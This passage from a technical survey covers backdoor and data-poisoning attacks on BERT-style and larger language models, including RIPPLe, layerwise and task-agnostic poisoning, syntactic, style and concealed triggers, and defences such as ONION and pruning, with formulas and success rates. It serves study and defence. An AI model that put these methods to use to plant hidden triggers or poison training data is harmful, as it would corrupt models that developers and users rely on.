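Spam was much harder to attack. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam's repeated talk of drugs and quick money makes it too easy to recognize for a few odd words to outweigh the rest. The 97% for plain poisoning is misleading, because a classifier that calls nearly every email legitimate would get about the same scores. The full method with a proxy reached 60.5%, but the spam filter's clean score fell from 99.0 to 68.8, and a victim would probably discard a filter that poor. For this test Kurita and colleagues also had to lower $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.00001, and they picked the new value using held-out Enron emails, which an attacker limited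 to the proxy wouldn't have. The 57.8% with known data would worry a victim most, because it lowered clean performance by only 0.2 points.

The triggers can also be meaningful words. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers for "positive". When the attacker knew the victim's data, the attack flipped every label, and accuracy on clean data was 92%. A company that planted this backdoor wouldn't need to insert the trigger later, because reviewers would type the company's name themselves.

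### How the victim's settings matter

These results depend on the victim's learning rate, which the attacker doesn't control. When the victim raised it to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 8, the full method flipped only 50.0% to 63.1% of SST-2 labels, depending on the attacker's data. RIPPLe without the surgery fell to between 10.3% and 50.5%, and with the Yelp and Amazon proxies it did worse than plain poisoning. An unpoisoned model flipped 6.3% under the same settings. The attack on toxicity detection was less affected, and the full method still flipped at least 81.7% of labels.

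Most of the damage came from the higher learning rate, which alone cut the full method's flip rate from 100% to 65.0%. The smaller batch alone left it at 99.7%. This fits the derivation, because the neglected second-order term grows with the square of $\eta$, so multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 makes that term 6.25 times larger and the first-order term only 2.5 times larger. Attackers can't easily prepare for this. When Kurita and colleagues also used the higher rate for the poisoning, clean accuracy fell and the backdoor was hardly any stronger.

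They suggest that victims could defend themselves by fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. This is easy to do, but the harsher settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two points, and an attacker can still use a backdoor that works half the time.

The harsher settings also show more clearly what each part of the attack contributes. Embedding surgery alone flipped 30.1% to 38.6% of SST-2 labels. Surgery before plain poisoning flipped 29.0% to 57.2%, with the highest rate coming from the Amazon proxy, where it slightly outperformed the full method. Surgery after RIPPLe flipped at most 38.0%, so the planted vector seems to help mainly as a starting point for the poisoned training.

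Victims with very little clean data are less likely to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned poisoned BERT classifiers on 64 clean examples. Backdoors made with embedding surgery and those made by plain poisoning both still worked on 100% of triggered texts, so this test gives little evidence about which attack is more persistent.

### Searching the vocabulary for triggers

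A checksum can confirm that a download matches what the publisher released, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Kurita and colleagues therefore proposed a test of the model itself, based on the fact that a good trigger is rare and changes the label almost every time.

For each word in the vocabulary, the defender inserts the word into a sample of texts and records how often the label flips to a given class. The defender then plots these flip rates against how often each word occurs in a large collection of books. Some ordinary words will also flip labels, since adding "excellent" to a lukewarm review may well make its label positive, but such words are fairly common. A rare word with a flip rate near 100% is therefore suspicious. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the five triggers had clearly higher flip rates than all other words of similar frequency. Yang and colleagues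 recommend much the same search, restricted to rare words.

The test is practical to run. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so with 100 sample texts the defender has to classify 3 million short inputs. But the test depends on the attack being strong, and the triggers were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the backdoor worked little more than half the time. It also tries only one word at a time, and Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers of several words would require better methods.

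Zhang and colleagues use word frequency in a different way, which requires a trusted copy of the original BERT. They measure how far each word's vector has moved from its value in the trusted copy. Training normally moves common words further than rare ones, so a rare word that has moved a long way is suspicious. They score each word as

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in the word's vector and $f_i$ is its frequency in normal text. In one poisoned sentiment model the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word less than 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original vectors. Combined with pruning and a little clean fine-tuning, this cut the success rate of an embedding-surgery backdoor from 100% to 9.2%. A backdoor from plain poisoning stayed at 100% under the same treatment, presumably because it wasn't stored in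 the word vectors alone.

### Poisoning the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tried to fix both weaknesses, the sensitivity to learning rate and the single-word triggers. They started from the observation that fine-tuning changes a network's upper layers more than its lower ones. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, had measured this by comparing the vectors inside BERT before and after fine-tuning. Training for question answering, or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, mainly changed the top few of BERT's twelve layers, but training it to parse grammar changed the network from about the fifth layer up. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) adds that the lower layers also change, but much less.

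Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the output of the last layer, and according to Li and colleagues most of the backdoor therefore ends up near the top, where fine-tuning does the most damage. They computed the loss at every layer instead. The marker at the front of the input has a vector after each of the twelve layers, and they fed all twelve into the same small classifier $F$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\Big[L_P\big(F(\hat H^i),\, y_t\big) + L_{FT}\big(F(H^i),\, y\big)\Big]$$

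$H^i$ is the marker's vector after layer $i$ for a clean text with true label $y$, and $\hat H^i$ is the same vector when the text contains the trigger. The sum is small only if even the first layers produce a vector pointing to the target label $y_t$ when the trigger is present. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues attached the classifier to each layer in turn and found that the lower layers still responded to the trigger, but the effect weakened in the top few.

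To make the trigger harder to find by searching the vocabulary, they used a pair of rare words. A third term in the loss trains the model to give texts containing only one of the words their true label, so neither word activates the backdoor alone. A defender testing every pair from a vocabulary of 30,000 would have to check about 450 million pairs. Comparing the model's word vectors with the originals might still reveal the pair, because the poisoned training has to use both words often, but Zhang and colleagues tried the layerwise attack only with single-word triggers.

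Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam, and inserted one trigger per text. These are the label flip rates:

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe, no surgery | Layerwise, single word | Layerwise, word pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
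| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |

Clean models flipped about 9% of the sentiment labels and less than 1% of the spam labels. On SST-2, layerwise poisoning roughly tripled the flip rate, but with word pairs it lowered clean accuracy by up to five points. On IMDb reviews with an SST-2 proxy, it added almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, because one trigger has less influence among some 230 words. When they inserted ten triggers, the flip rate rose from 15.0% to 55.7%. For the same reason, a defender who searches for triggers by inserting one word into a long text could miss a backdoor.

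The word pairs worked better than single words on all four spam tests, although nobody had designed them to. Li and colleagues suppose that learning a link between two words has a stronger effect on the model than learning one word, but they didn't test this.

The table may overstate how much layerwise poisoning adds to the earlier attack. Li and colleagues left out embedding surgery, which had kept the earlier attack above 50% under harsh settings, because it edits word vectors directly and they considered the comparison unfair. Their learning rate of 0.0001 is also twice the highest rate they describe as normal for BERT. At 0.00002 all the attacks worked, and plain poisoning and RIPPLe fell below 50% only at about 0.00007. The older methods might have worked well enough against a victim who used ordinary settings.

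### The same problem in larger models

According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), neither attack suits today's large models, because both were built for encoders and classification, need a lot of poisoned data and tend to disturb unrelated tasks. The nested problem still applies to these models, including when the victim trains only an adapter, the case that *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) addresses.

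Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also addressed the conflict between gradients, but they adjusted the trigger instead of penalising the weights. They searched for a sequence of tokens whose poison gradient points in a similar direction to the clean one, then poisoned the model in the ordinary way. In one test, a trigger of arbitrary rare tokens had a gradient similarity of 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. On a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, the rare-token trigger had a success rate of 4% after fine-tuning, compared with 100% for the optimised one. The optimised trigger's success rate did drop to 67% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model when the victim trained it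 further on mathematics and code without any sentiment data.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, tackled the inner optimisation more directly. Before each update, their attacker simulates 50 steps of a victim's fine-tuning on general instructions, then uses the gradient of the resulting model's loss to change the weights from before the simulation. Each update takes far more compute than in RIPPLe, but accounts for 50 steps of fine-tuning instead of one. They used the method to hide behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning and needs no trigger in the input. A Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before the victim's fine-tuning, and with between 55.5% and 94.7% after fine-tuning on one of four harmless datasets. The same fine-tuning also raised the rate in an untampered model, but only to between 11.0% and 42.7%.

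## Backdoors planted before the task is known

RIPPLe, the BERT attack of Kurita and colleagues, needs labelled data from the victim's task or a similar one. But the same BERT model may end up in a spam filter, a news sorter or a system that finds names in text, and an attacker who doesn't know the task has no labels to train the model towards. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, and Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, solved this in much the same way, by tying each trigger to a fixed output vector of the encoder instead of a label.

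### A fixed vector instead of a label

Shen and colleagues chose a vector $V$ in advance and trained BERT to output it at the front marker whenever the text contained the trigger. The victim's classification layer will read the output at that position. If the link between trigger and vector survives fine-tuning, the layer receives nearly the same vector for every text containing the trigger and assigns the same label, regardless of the rest of the text.

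The attacker starts with two copies of the finished BERT, freezes one as a reference and trains the other. On clean text, the loss keeps all the output vectors close to those of the reference:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{i} \text{MSE}(T_i,\, T'_i)$$

$T_i$ is the trained copy's vector for token $i$, $T'_i$ is the reference's vector, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their entries. On text with the trigger, only the marker, token 0, has a different target:

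$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \text{MSE}(T_0,\, V) + \sum_{i \neq 0} \text{MSE}(T_i,\, T'_i)$$

Without the clean loss, the model would also output $V$ for clean text. Neither loss needs labelled examples. Shen and colleagues used 100,000 clean passages from Wikipedia and 20,000 more for each of nine triggers. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) used this attack to poison the base version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in less than 25 minutes on one graphics card.

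*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how such training changes BERT's output, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a clean BERT, the outputs for texts with and without a trigger had a similarity of 0.97. In a backdoored BERT, that similarity was 0.08, while the outputs for different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99.

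Unlike embedding surgery, this backdoor doesn't depend on the trigger's word vector. When Shen and colleagues replaced all of the backdoored model's word vectors with the original ones, texts containing the trigger still produced $V$. Resetting suspicious word vectors, as *Fine-mixing* does, would therefore not remove the backdoor.

### How the vector becomes a label

Suppose the encoder's output had two numbers instead of BERT's 768. The attacker ties trigger A to (1, 1) and trigger B to (−1, −1). A victim adds a layer that computes the score $w \cdot h + b$ for an output vector $h$ and calls a review positive if the score is above 0. After fine-tuning, a typical positive review gives $h = (0.8, -0.3)$ and a typical negative one gives $(-0.6, 0.4)$. Three victims with the same task could end up with these layers:

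| $w$ and $b$ | Positive review | Negative review | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 (positive) | −0.9 (negative) |
| (1, −2), 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 (negative) | 1.1 (positive) |
| (0.5, −0.4), 0.2 | 0.72 | −0.26 | 0.3 (positive) | 0.1 (positive) |

All three layers classify the clean reviews correctly, but the first victim's layer classifies reviews with trigger A as positive, while the second's classifies them as negative. The third's classifies reviews with either trigger as positive, so the attacker cannot make a good review come out negative. Opposite vectors score $w \cdot V + b$ and $-w \cdot V + b$, which have different signs only if $w \cdot V$ is larger in magnitude than $b$.

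The attacker therefore can't fix the label beforehand and has to query the finished model to learn it, unlike an attacker using RIPPLe. Zhang and colleagues submitted each trigger on its own and recorded the label. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, found that this can be misleading, because a trigger alone sometimes produces a different vector from the same trigger inside a text. They instead inserted each trigger into ordinary texts and took the most frequent label. The attacker then looks for a planted trigger that gives the wanted label, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes.

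### Results across tasks and models

Shen and colleagues tested their attack on twelve classification datasets, usually fine-tuning on 8,000 examples. They mostly reported how many copies of the trigger it took, on average, to flip a label, because longer texts need more copies. For comparison, they poisoned other BERT models with RIPPLe on SST-2 and fine-tuned those on the same datasets:

| Victim's data | Average length in words | Fixed vector | RIPPLe, poisoned on SST-2 |
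|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twitter (abuse) | 37 | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 99 | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 299 | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Enron (spam) | 327 | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Ling-Spam (spam) | 884 | 6.17 | 8.85 |

RIPPLe had been prepared for a different task than abuse or spam detection, so the comparison on those datasets shows how much less effective an attack is when the attacker guesses the task wrongly, rather than a flaw in RIPPLe. Spam detection was again hard to attack. Length doesn't fully explain this, because Enron emails needed three times as many triggers as IMDb reviews of similar length.

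In a separate test with a single trigger at the start of each text, the attack success rate averaged 78.3% over six triggers and ranged from 59.8% to 98.7%. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. The attack also worked on RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa, XLNet and BART. On these models, flipping an Amazon label took between 1.00 and 3.13 copies of the trigger on average.

For a task that labels every word, Shen and colleagues set the vectors of all tokens, not just the marker's. A model fine-tuned to find names then went from labelling 98.47% of them correctly to almost none. They also uploaded backdoored models, with a clear warning, to Hugging Face, a large public model repository. Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious.

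### NeuBA and BadPre

Zhang and colleagues' neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA) also trains the model to map texts containing a trigger to chosen vectors, but it preserves normal behaviour by continuing BERT's original pretraining on clean text instead of copying a reference model. On sentiment, toxicity and spam tasks, its attack success rate was 91.9% to 100% for BERT and 96.7% to 100% for RoBERTa.

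These figures are based on the best result for each label. When Shen and colleagues tested the published NeuBA model, one trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the other five succeeded only 6.5% to 29.8% of the time. An attacker could reliably force one label with that trigger, but may have no trigger that works for a different label.

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) corrupted the pretraining task. They inserted triggers into some of the training text and replaced the correct answers for the hidden words with random words. The attacker sets no target vector or label and only wants the later model to be wrong.

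The poisoned BERT was fine-tuned for ten tasks. With a trigger in the input, its accuracy on SST-2 fell to 51.3%, compared with 92.2% for a clean model on the same inputs. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 33.0% on a three-label task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The score for finding names fell from 88.0 to 40.9, and the score for question answering fell less, from 75.0 to 60.9. Without triggers, most scores dropped by less than 1%, though the score on one small inference task dropped by five points.

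BadPre's classification results are about what a model would score if it gave every triggered text the same label. In a paraphrase detection test, for example, the backdoored model missed every paraphrase. BadPre may therefore have pushed triggered texts towards a common vector, even though nobody chose that vector.

The wrong answers had to be random for the backdoor to carry over to later tasks. When Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead, accuracy on SST-2 sentences containing the trigger stayed at 92.3%. They suggest that a word and its antonym fit the same contexts, so learning to swap them hardly changes how the model represents a text.

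### Reaching more labels

An attacker who wants a particular label needs triggers that produce different output vectors. Shen and colleagues divided BERT's 768 output numbers into three blocks and filled each block with either 1 or −1, which gives $2^3 = 8$ vectors, one per trigger. Over repeated runs, these eight triggers reached 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four topics, but 67.8% in a dataset with nine labels. Using sixteen triggers raised coverage of the nine labels to 82%.

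Du and colleagues replaced hand-picked vectors with learned ones. Their method, UOR, treats clean texts and the texts for each trigger as separate groups and trains the encoder with a contrastive loss:

$$L_{i,p} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_p$ are the output vectors of two texts from the same group, the sum runs over all texts other than $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when a group's vectors lie close together and far from those of other groups, so training spreads the triggers across the output space. A second loss keeps clean texts near their original vectors. An extended version also searches rare words for triggers that spread out well.

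Du and colleagues scored each attack by taking the best trigger's success rate for each label, counting labels that no trigger reached as zero, and averaging over all labels:

| Dataset | Labels | Triggers | NeuBA | Shen's cube | UOR | UOR with trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 43.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 30.3% | 36.7% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 15 | 26.9% | 24.1% | 43.5% | 75.8% |
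| DBpedia | 14 | 15 | 3.7% | 33.9% | 52.9% | 74.7% |

Learned vectors helped a great deal, but they didn't guarantee that the triggers would cover every label. On a Twitter dataset with two labels, three triggers from Shen's cube each worked 100% of the time, but all gave the same label, so the score was 50%. UOR without the trigger search had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that in an image model with batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, all six NeuBA triggers gave the same label on two of three tasks.

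### What weakens the backdoor

Fine-tuning on a large amount of clean data can remove the backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers worked about equally well until the set reached 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Few victims have that much data, however. About three quarters of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues counted on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. Training longer on the same data was less effective, as most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off over 25 passes.

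A higher learning rate also weakened NeuBA, as it had RIPPLe.

The evidence on common words as triggers is mixed. In the NeuBA tests, triggers that occurred in the victim's data did much worse than rare ones, with success rates below 20% on Enron. Shen and colleagues found no such pattern on Amazon reviews. A word that appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data needed only 1.72 copies on average to work as a trigger, while one that appeared 128 times needed 3.46. Sentiment words were much worse triggers. For example, "bad" needed 14.8 copies. Shen and colleagues suppose that fine-tuning mainly changes how the model treats words that matter for the task, and affects other words less, even common ones.

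Defenders can also reset part of the model to random values before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues did this to the small layer at the top of BERT that processes the marker's vector. On SST-2, NeuBA's success rate fell from 100% to 58.0% for the positive label and from 93.0% to 7.2% for the negative one. Fine-pruning reduced the two rates to 8.7% and 12.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point, although the attack still succeeded 44.6% of the time for one toxicity label. But Zhang and colleagues chose how much to prune on each dataset partly by how well it stopped the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the triggers can't measure.

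Neither defence worked as well on the other attacks. Against the attack of Shen and colleagues, pruning 30% of the neurons lowered clean accuracy from 98.35% to 89.45% and left most triggers as effective as before. Du and colleagues found that neither resetting the top layers nor pruning stopped UOR. They suggest that the lower layers already link the trigger to a distinctive output, so changing the top layers only changes which label the trigger produces.

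### Prompt-based learning

Some ways of adapting a model, such as prompt-based learning, change it much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. The victim turns classification into the pretraining task of predicting a hidden word. For a film review, the victim might add "It was" followed by a hidden word, and treat "good" and "bad" as the two labels. Pretraining has already taught the model to fill such gaps, so a few examples are enough to adapt it.

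In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted NeuBA to this setting by fixing the output vector at the hidden word instead of at the marker. They planted six triggers in the large version of RoBERTa with one pass over 30,000 sentences. They then fine-tuned the model as a victim would, on 16 examples per label, or 64 for detecting fake reviews and fake news.

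The attack success rate averaged 99.5% over six datasets and stayed high with up to 128 examples per label. Xu and colleagues counted a success if any of the six triggers changed a correct prediction, which is easier than succeeding with one particular trigger. Still, such a high rate means the triggers led to more than one label, because triggers that all led to the same label could not have changed correct predictions of that label.

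Another defense deleted every word whose removal made the text more probable under a separate language model. This filter lowered the backdoor's success rate only to 87.9% on hate speech and 79.7% on sentiment, and it reduced clean accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, respectively.

Prompt-based classifiers also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. Xu and colleagues searched an untampered RoBERTa model for short phrases that made it worse at predicting hidden words. Trying three such phrases flipped an average of 49.9% of correct predictions in prompt-based classifiers, compared with about 18% for random words. A similar search against classifiers made by ordinary fine-tuning found phrases that did barely better than random words.

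Prompt-tuning freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small set of added parameters for each task. Wei and colleagues found that a backdoor gradually faded as the victim fine-tuned the model on more data, but persisted under prompt-tuning because the poisoned weights never changed. Victims often use one frozen model for several tasks, so a single backdoor can affect all of them.

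## Triggers and poison that read as ordinary text

A rare trigger word is easy to hide from someone who only checks accuracy, but it looks out of place in a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this in *ONION*, a defence in which a separate language model finds the words that don't fit and the defender deletes them before the text goes to the classifier. Xu and colleagues' filter for prompt-based classifiers uses the same idea. ONION needs neither the training data nor the classifier's weights, so it also suits people who have downloaded a model and can't retrain it.

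### Scoring a sentence with ONION

The language model, GPT-2 in these tests, first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence. It then computes the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without word $i$, for each word in turn. The word's suspicion score is the difference:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the sentence becomes much more probable without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without losing accuracy on clean validation texts.

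One of the test sentences predicts that Arnold's jump from little screen to big will leave many people frowning, and it contains a two-letter nonsense word as the trigger. Suppose that the whole sentence has a perplexity of 480 and that the threshold is 60. With these invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Word left out | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score | ONION's decision |
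|---|---|---|---|
| the trigger | 210 | 270 | delete |
| "screen" | 400 | 80 | delete |
| "frowns" | 450 | 30 | keep |
| "few" | 530 | −50 | keep |

In the real test, ONION also deleted the trigger and "screen". The backdoor stayed inactive, and deleting "screen" barely changed the result.

The ONION defense removed the trigger from 690 of 912 film-review sentences when tested against a rare-word backdoor in BERT. The attack still succeeded on every sentence that kept the trigger but on only 18% of the others, or 38% overall. Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered attack success rates by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. More common trigger words didn't help the attacker. On news articles, ONION reduced the success rate of BERT backdoors to about 13% with these triggers, compared with 52% with rare words.

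ONION was weaker against a whole trigger sentence like the one Dai and Chen used. On film reviews, that backdoor still worked 76% of the time because, as *RAP* (2021) explains, a natural sentence hardly raises the perplexity of the text around it. Qi and colleagues also tried cleaning the training data with ONION before training BERT. This cut the rare-word attack's success rate by 87 points but the trigger-sentence attack's by only 3, because ONION left fragments of the sentence behind and the model learned those as triggers.

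### Sentence structure as a trigger

Within a year, several of the same researchers had designed a trigger based on sentence structure rather than any particular word. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause as its trigger. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

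The attacker looks for a sentence structure that the paraphrasing network can produce well but that is rare in the training data. The network rewrites some of the training sentences in this structure, and the attacker gives them the target label. Rarity matters here, as it does for trigger words. The structure chosen for the film-review data made up 0.01% of the sentences. When the attacker used the most common structure, which made up 32%, the success rate on validation data fell from 96.9% to 88.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 86.6%.

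The attacker also discards paraphrases with repeated words or a very high perplexity under GPT-2, the language model that ONION uses. The remaining poisoned sentences had an average perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for normal sentences and 302 for sentences with an inserted rare word.

### Writing style as a trigger

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a writing style in the same way. They considered the styles of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets, and picked the one that the victim model could most easily tell apart from the original sentences. For BERT on film reviews, this was biblical style, which gave a success rate of 94.7%. Tweet style was the hardest to distinguish from the originals and reached only 72.3%.

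This attacker controls the training as well as the data. A second loss trains the model to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, to make it more sensitive to style. This loss added little, since the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time without it.

The table shows attack success rates on BERT without and with ONION. The first three rows come from the test of sentence structure and the last three from the test of style.

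| Dataset | Hidden trigger | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Structure or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | structure | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 81.3% | 98.2% → 98.0% |
| Offensive posts | structure | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 58.7% | 99.2% → 98.9% |
| News topics | structure | 100% → 52.3% | 100% → 36.6% | 99.9% → 97.7% |
| Film reviews | style | 100% → 24.6% | 100% → 30.9% | 94.7% → 94.6% |
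| Hate speech | style | 99.7% → 7.1% | 99.9% → 32.6% | 90.7% → 89.2% |
| News topics | style | 99.9% → 52.9% | 99.8% → 56.5% | 97.6% → 97.3% |

ONION had almost no effect on either hidden trigger, as one would expect of a method that deletes single words. Its effect on the older attacks varied a lot. After ONION filtering, two nearly identical trigger sentences for film reviews still had a success rate of 81.3% in one paper and 30.9% in the other, so a single ONION result is weak evidence of how well an attack resists filtering. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar spread for large language models. On news topics, ONION cut one attack's success rate to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while two others stayed above 98%.

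### How much poison the hidden triggers need

Sentence structure is harder for a model to learn than a word, and the structure attack used far more poison than earlier attacks. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, or 30% when they then fine-tuned BERT on clean data. By comparison, Dai and Chen's trigger sentences worked well at 1%. For film reviews, 20% is almost 1,400 of 6,920 sentences. After clean fine-tuning, the structure attack still succeeded 91.5% of the time on film reviews and at least 99% on the other two datasets. For the style attack, the researchers chose the poisoning rate that worked best without lowering clean accuracy too much, but they don't report it. Researchers still use the structure trigger to test defences, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class.

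As with RIPPLe, such rates are realistic only for an attacker who supplies the whole dataset or the finished model.

So much poison should also be visible to a defender who looks at the dataset as a whole. In both papers, annotators saw 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 normal ones and judged whether a machine had altered each. They did very badly on the hidden triggers, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 9.9 for structure and 15.1 for style, compared with 72.5 or more for rare words and inserted sentences. But they judged one sentence at a time, whereas a simple count across the dataset would show that a structure normally found in 0.01% of sentences appears in about a fifth of them, nearly always with the same label. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) argues that a distinctive style such as the Bible's may work better as a trigger but is easier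 to spot as an outlier, and that text with a low perplexity can still look unnatural next to the rest of its dataset.

### Does the paraphrase keep its label?

The success rates are accurate only if rewriting a sentence doesn't change its true label. If paraphrasing makes a negative review positive, a classifier that labels it "positive" is right, but the result still counts as a success for the attacker.

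Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning of the original. "Interesting and fun" became "interesting and funny", and a sharp remark about a film made with as little wit as possible became nearly meaningless. Qi and colleagues had annotators check 200 paraphrases from each method, and only 49.5% of the style paraphrases and 43% of the structural ones kept the original sentiment. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for backdoors, because the annotators were judging adversarial examples, which the researchers had selected for fooling a clean classifier. A paraphrase that changes the meaning is more likely to do so. Still, *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also suggests that style transfer may change true labels.

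A simple control would be to give the same paraphrases to a clean model and count how often it outputs the target label, but neither paper reports this. Without that control, the news results are the most convincing, because a rewritten sports report is still about sports and both attacks succeeded on news more than 97% of the time, even with ONION.

Defenders can also paraphrase inputs. Qi and colleagues translated film reviews into Chinese and back before classifying them, which cut the rare-word attack's success rate on BERT to 49.9% but left the structure attack's at 91.6%. Rewriting every input in a common sentence structure lowered the structure attack's success rate to 62.0%, but it also lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy from 90.9% to 79.3%. Qi and colleagues consider both defences impractical for this reason.

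### Poison that never contains its trigger

In all these attacks, the trigger appears in every poisoned example. A company that noticed its classifier rated every film with a certain title positively could search the training data for that title and delete what it found. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made this search useless with poisoned examples that share no token with the trigger. The trigger is a phrase that people already use, such as the name of a James Bond film, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything once the model is deployed. The same is true of the ordinary file paths that serve as triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

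This works because a training example affects the model only through the change it makes to the weights. Let $L_{adv}$ be the loss on sentences that contain the trigger phrase and carry the attacker's label. A small training step on a poisoned example lowers $L_{adv}$ if the gradient of the example's own loss points in a similar direction to the gradient of $L_{adv}$. RIPPLe's penalty is based on the same condition, but RIPPLe adjusts the weights to meet it, while this attack adjusts the text of the poisoned example. The example doesn't need to contain the trigger, as long as training on it moves the weights in much the same way as training on sentences that do.

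Wallace and colleagues start with a negative sentence that contains the trigger phrase and label it positive. They simulate one training step and compute the gradient of the resulting $L_{adv}$ with respect to each token's vector in the sentence. They use this gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, try the 50 most promising, keep the best and repeat until no token of the trigger phrase is left. Since an attacker can't know the victim's weights, they average over several clean models from different random starts and stages of training, and test the poison on newly trained models. They still assume that the attacker can guess the architecture and knows something about the data.

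The first test used a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with 67,439 training examples. With 50 concealed examples, a poisoning rate of about 0.07%, the model labelled 49% of negative sentences about the James Bond film as positive. With 50 examples that openly contained the trigger, it labelled 100% of them as positive. Accuracy on ordinary validation text fell by at most 0.1 points.

Text generation was harder to control. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments so that it would write negative remarks after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its continuations were negative. In a separate test, up to 150 concealed examples made a translation model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, although these examples could contain the word "coffee". With unconcealed examples, the rate reached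 100% once there were more than 30.

Much of the concealed poison isn't fluent English, but a filter like ONION's would struggle to separate it from real reviews because film critics also write unusual sentences. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the 6,970 full training sentences by perplexity, a defender who read the top 622 would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A defender who already knew the trigger could look for training examples that the model represents similarly to misclassified sentences about the film, and would have found 42 of the 50 after reading 1,555 examples. Stopping training early also weakened the backdoor, because the model learned it more slowly than the task, but a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

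### Concealed poison in pretraining

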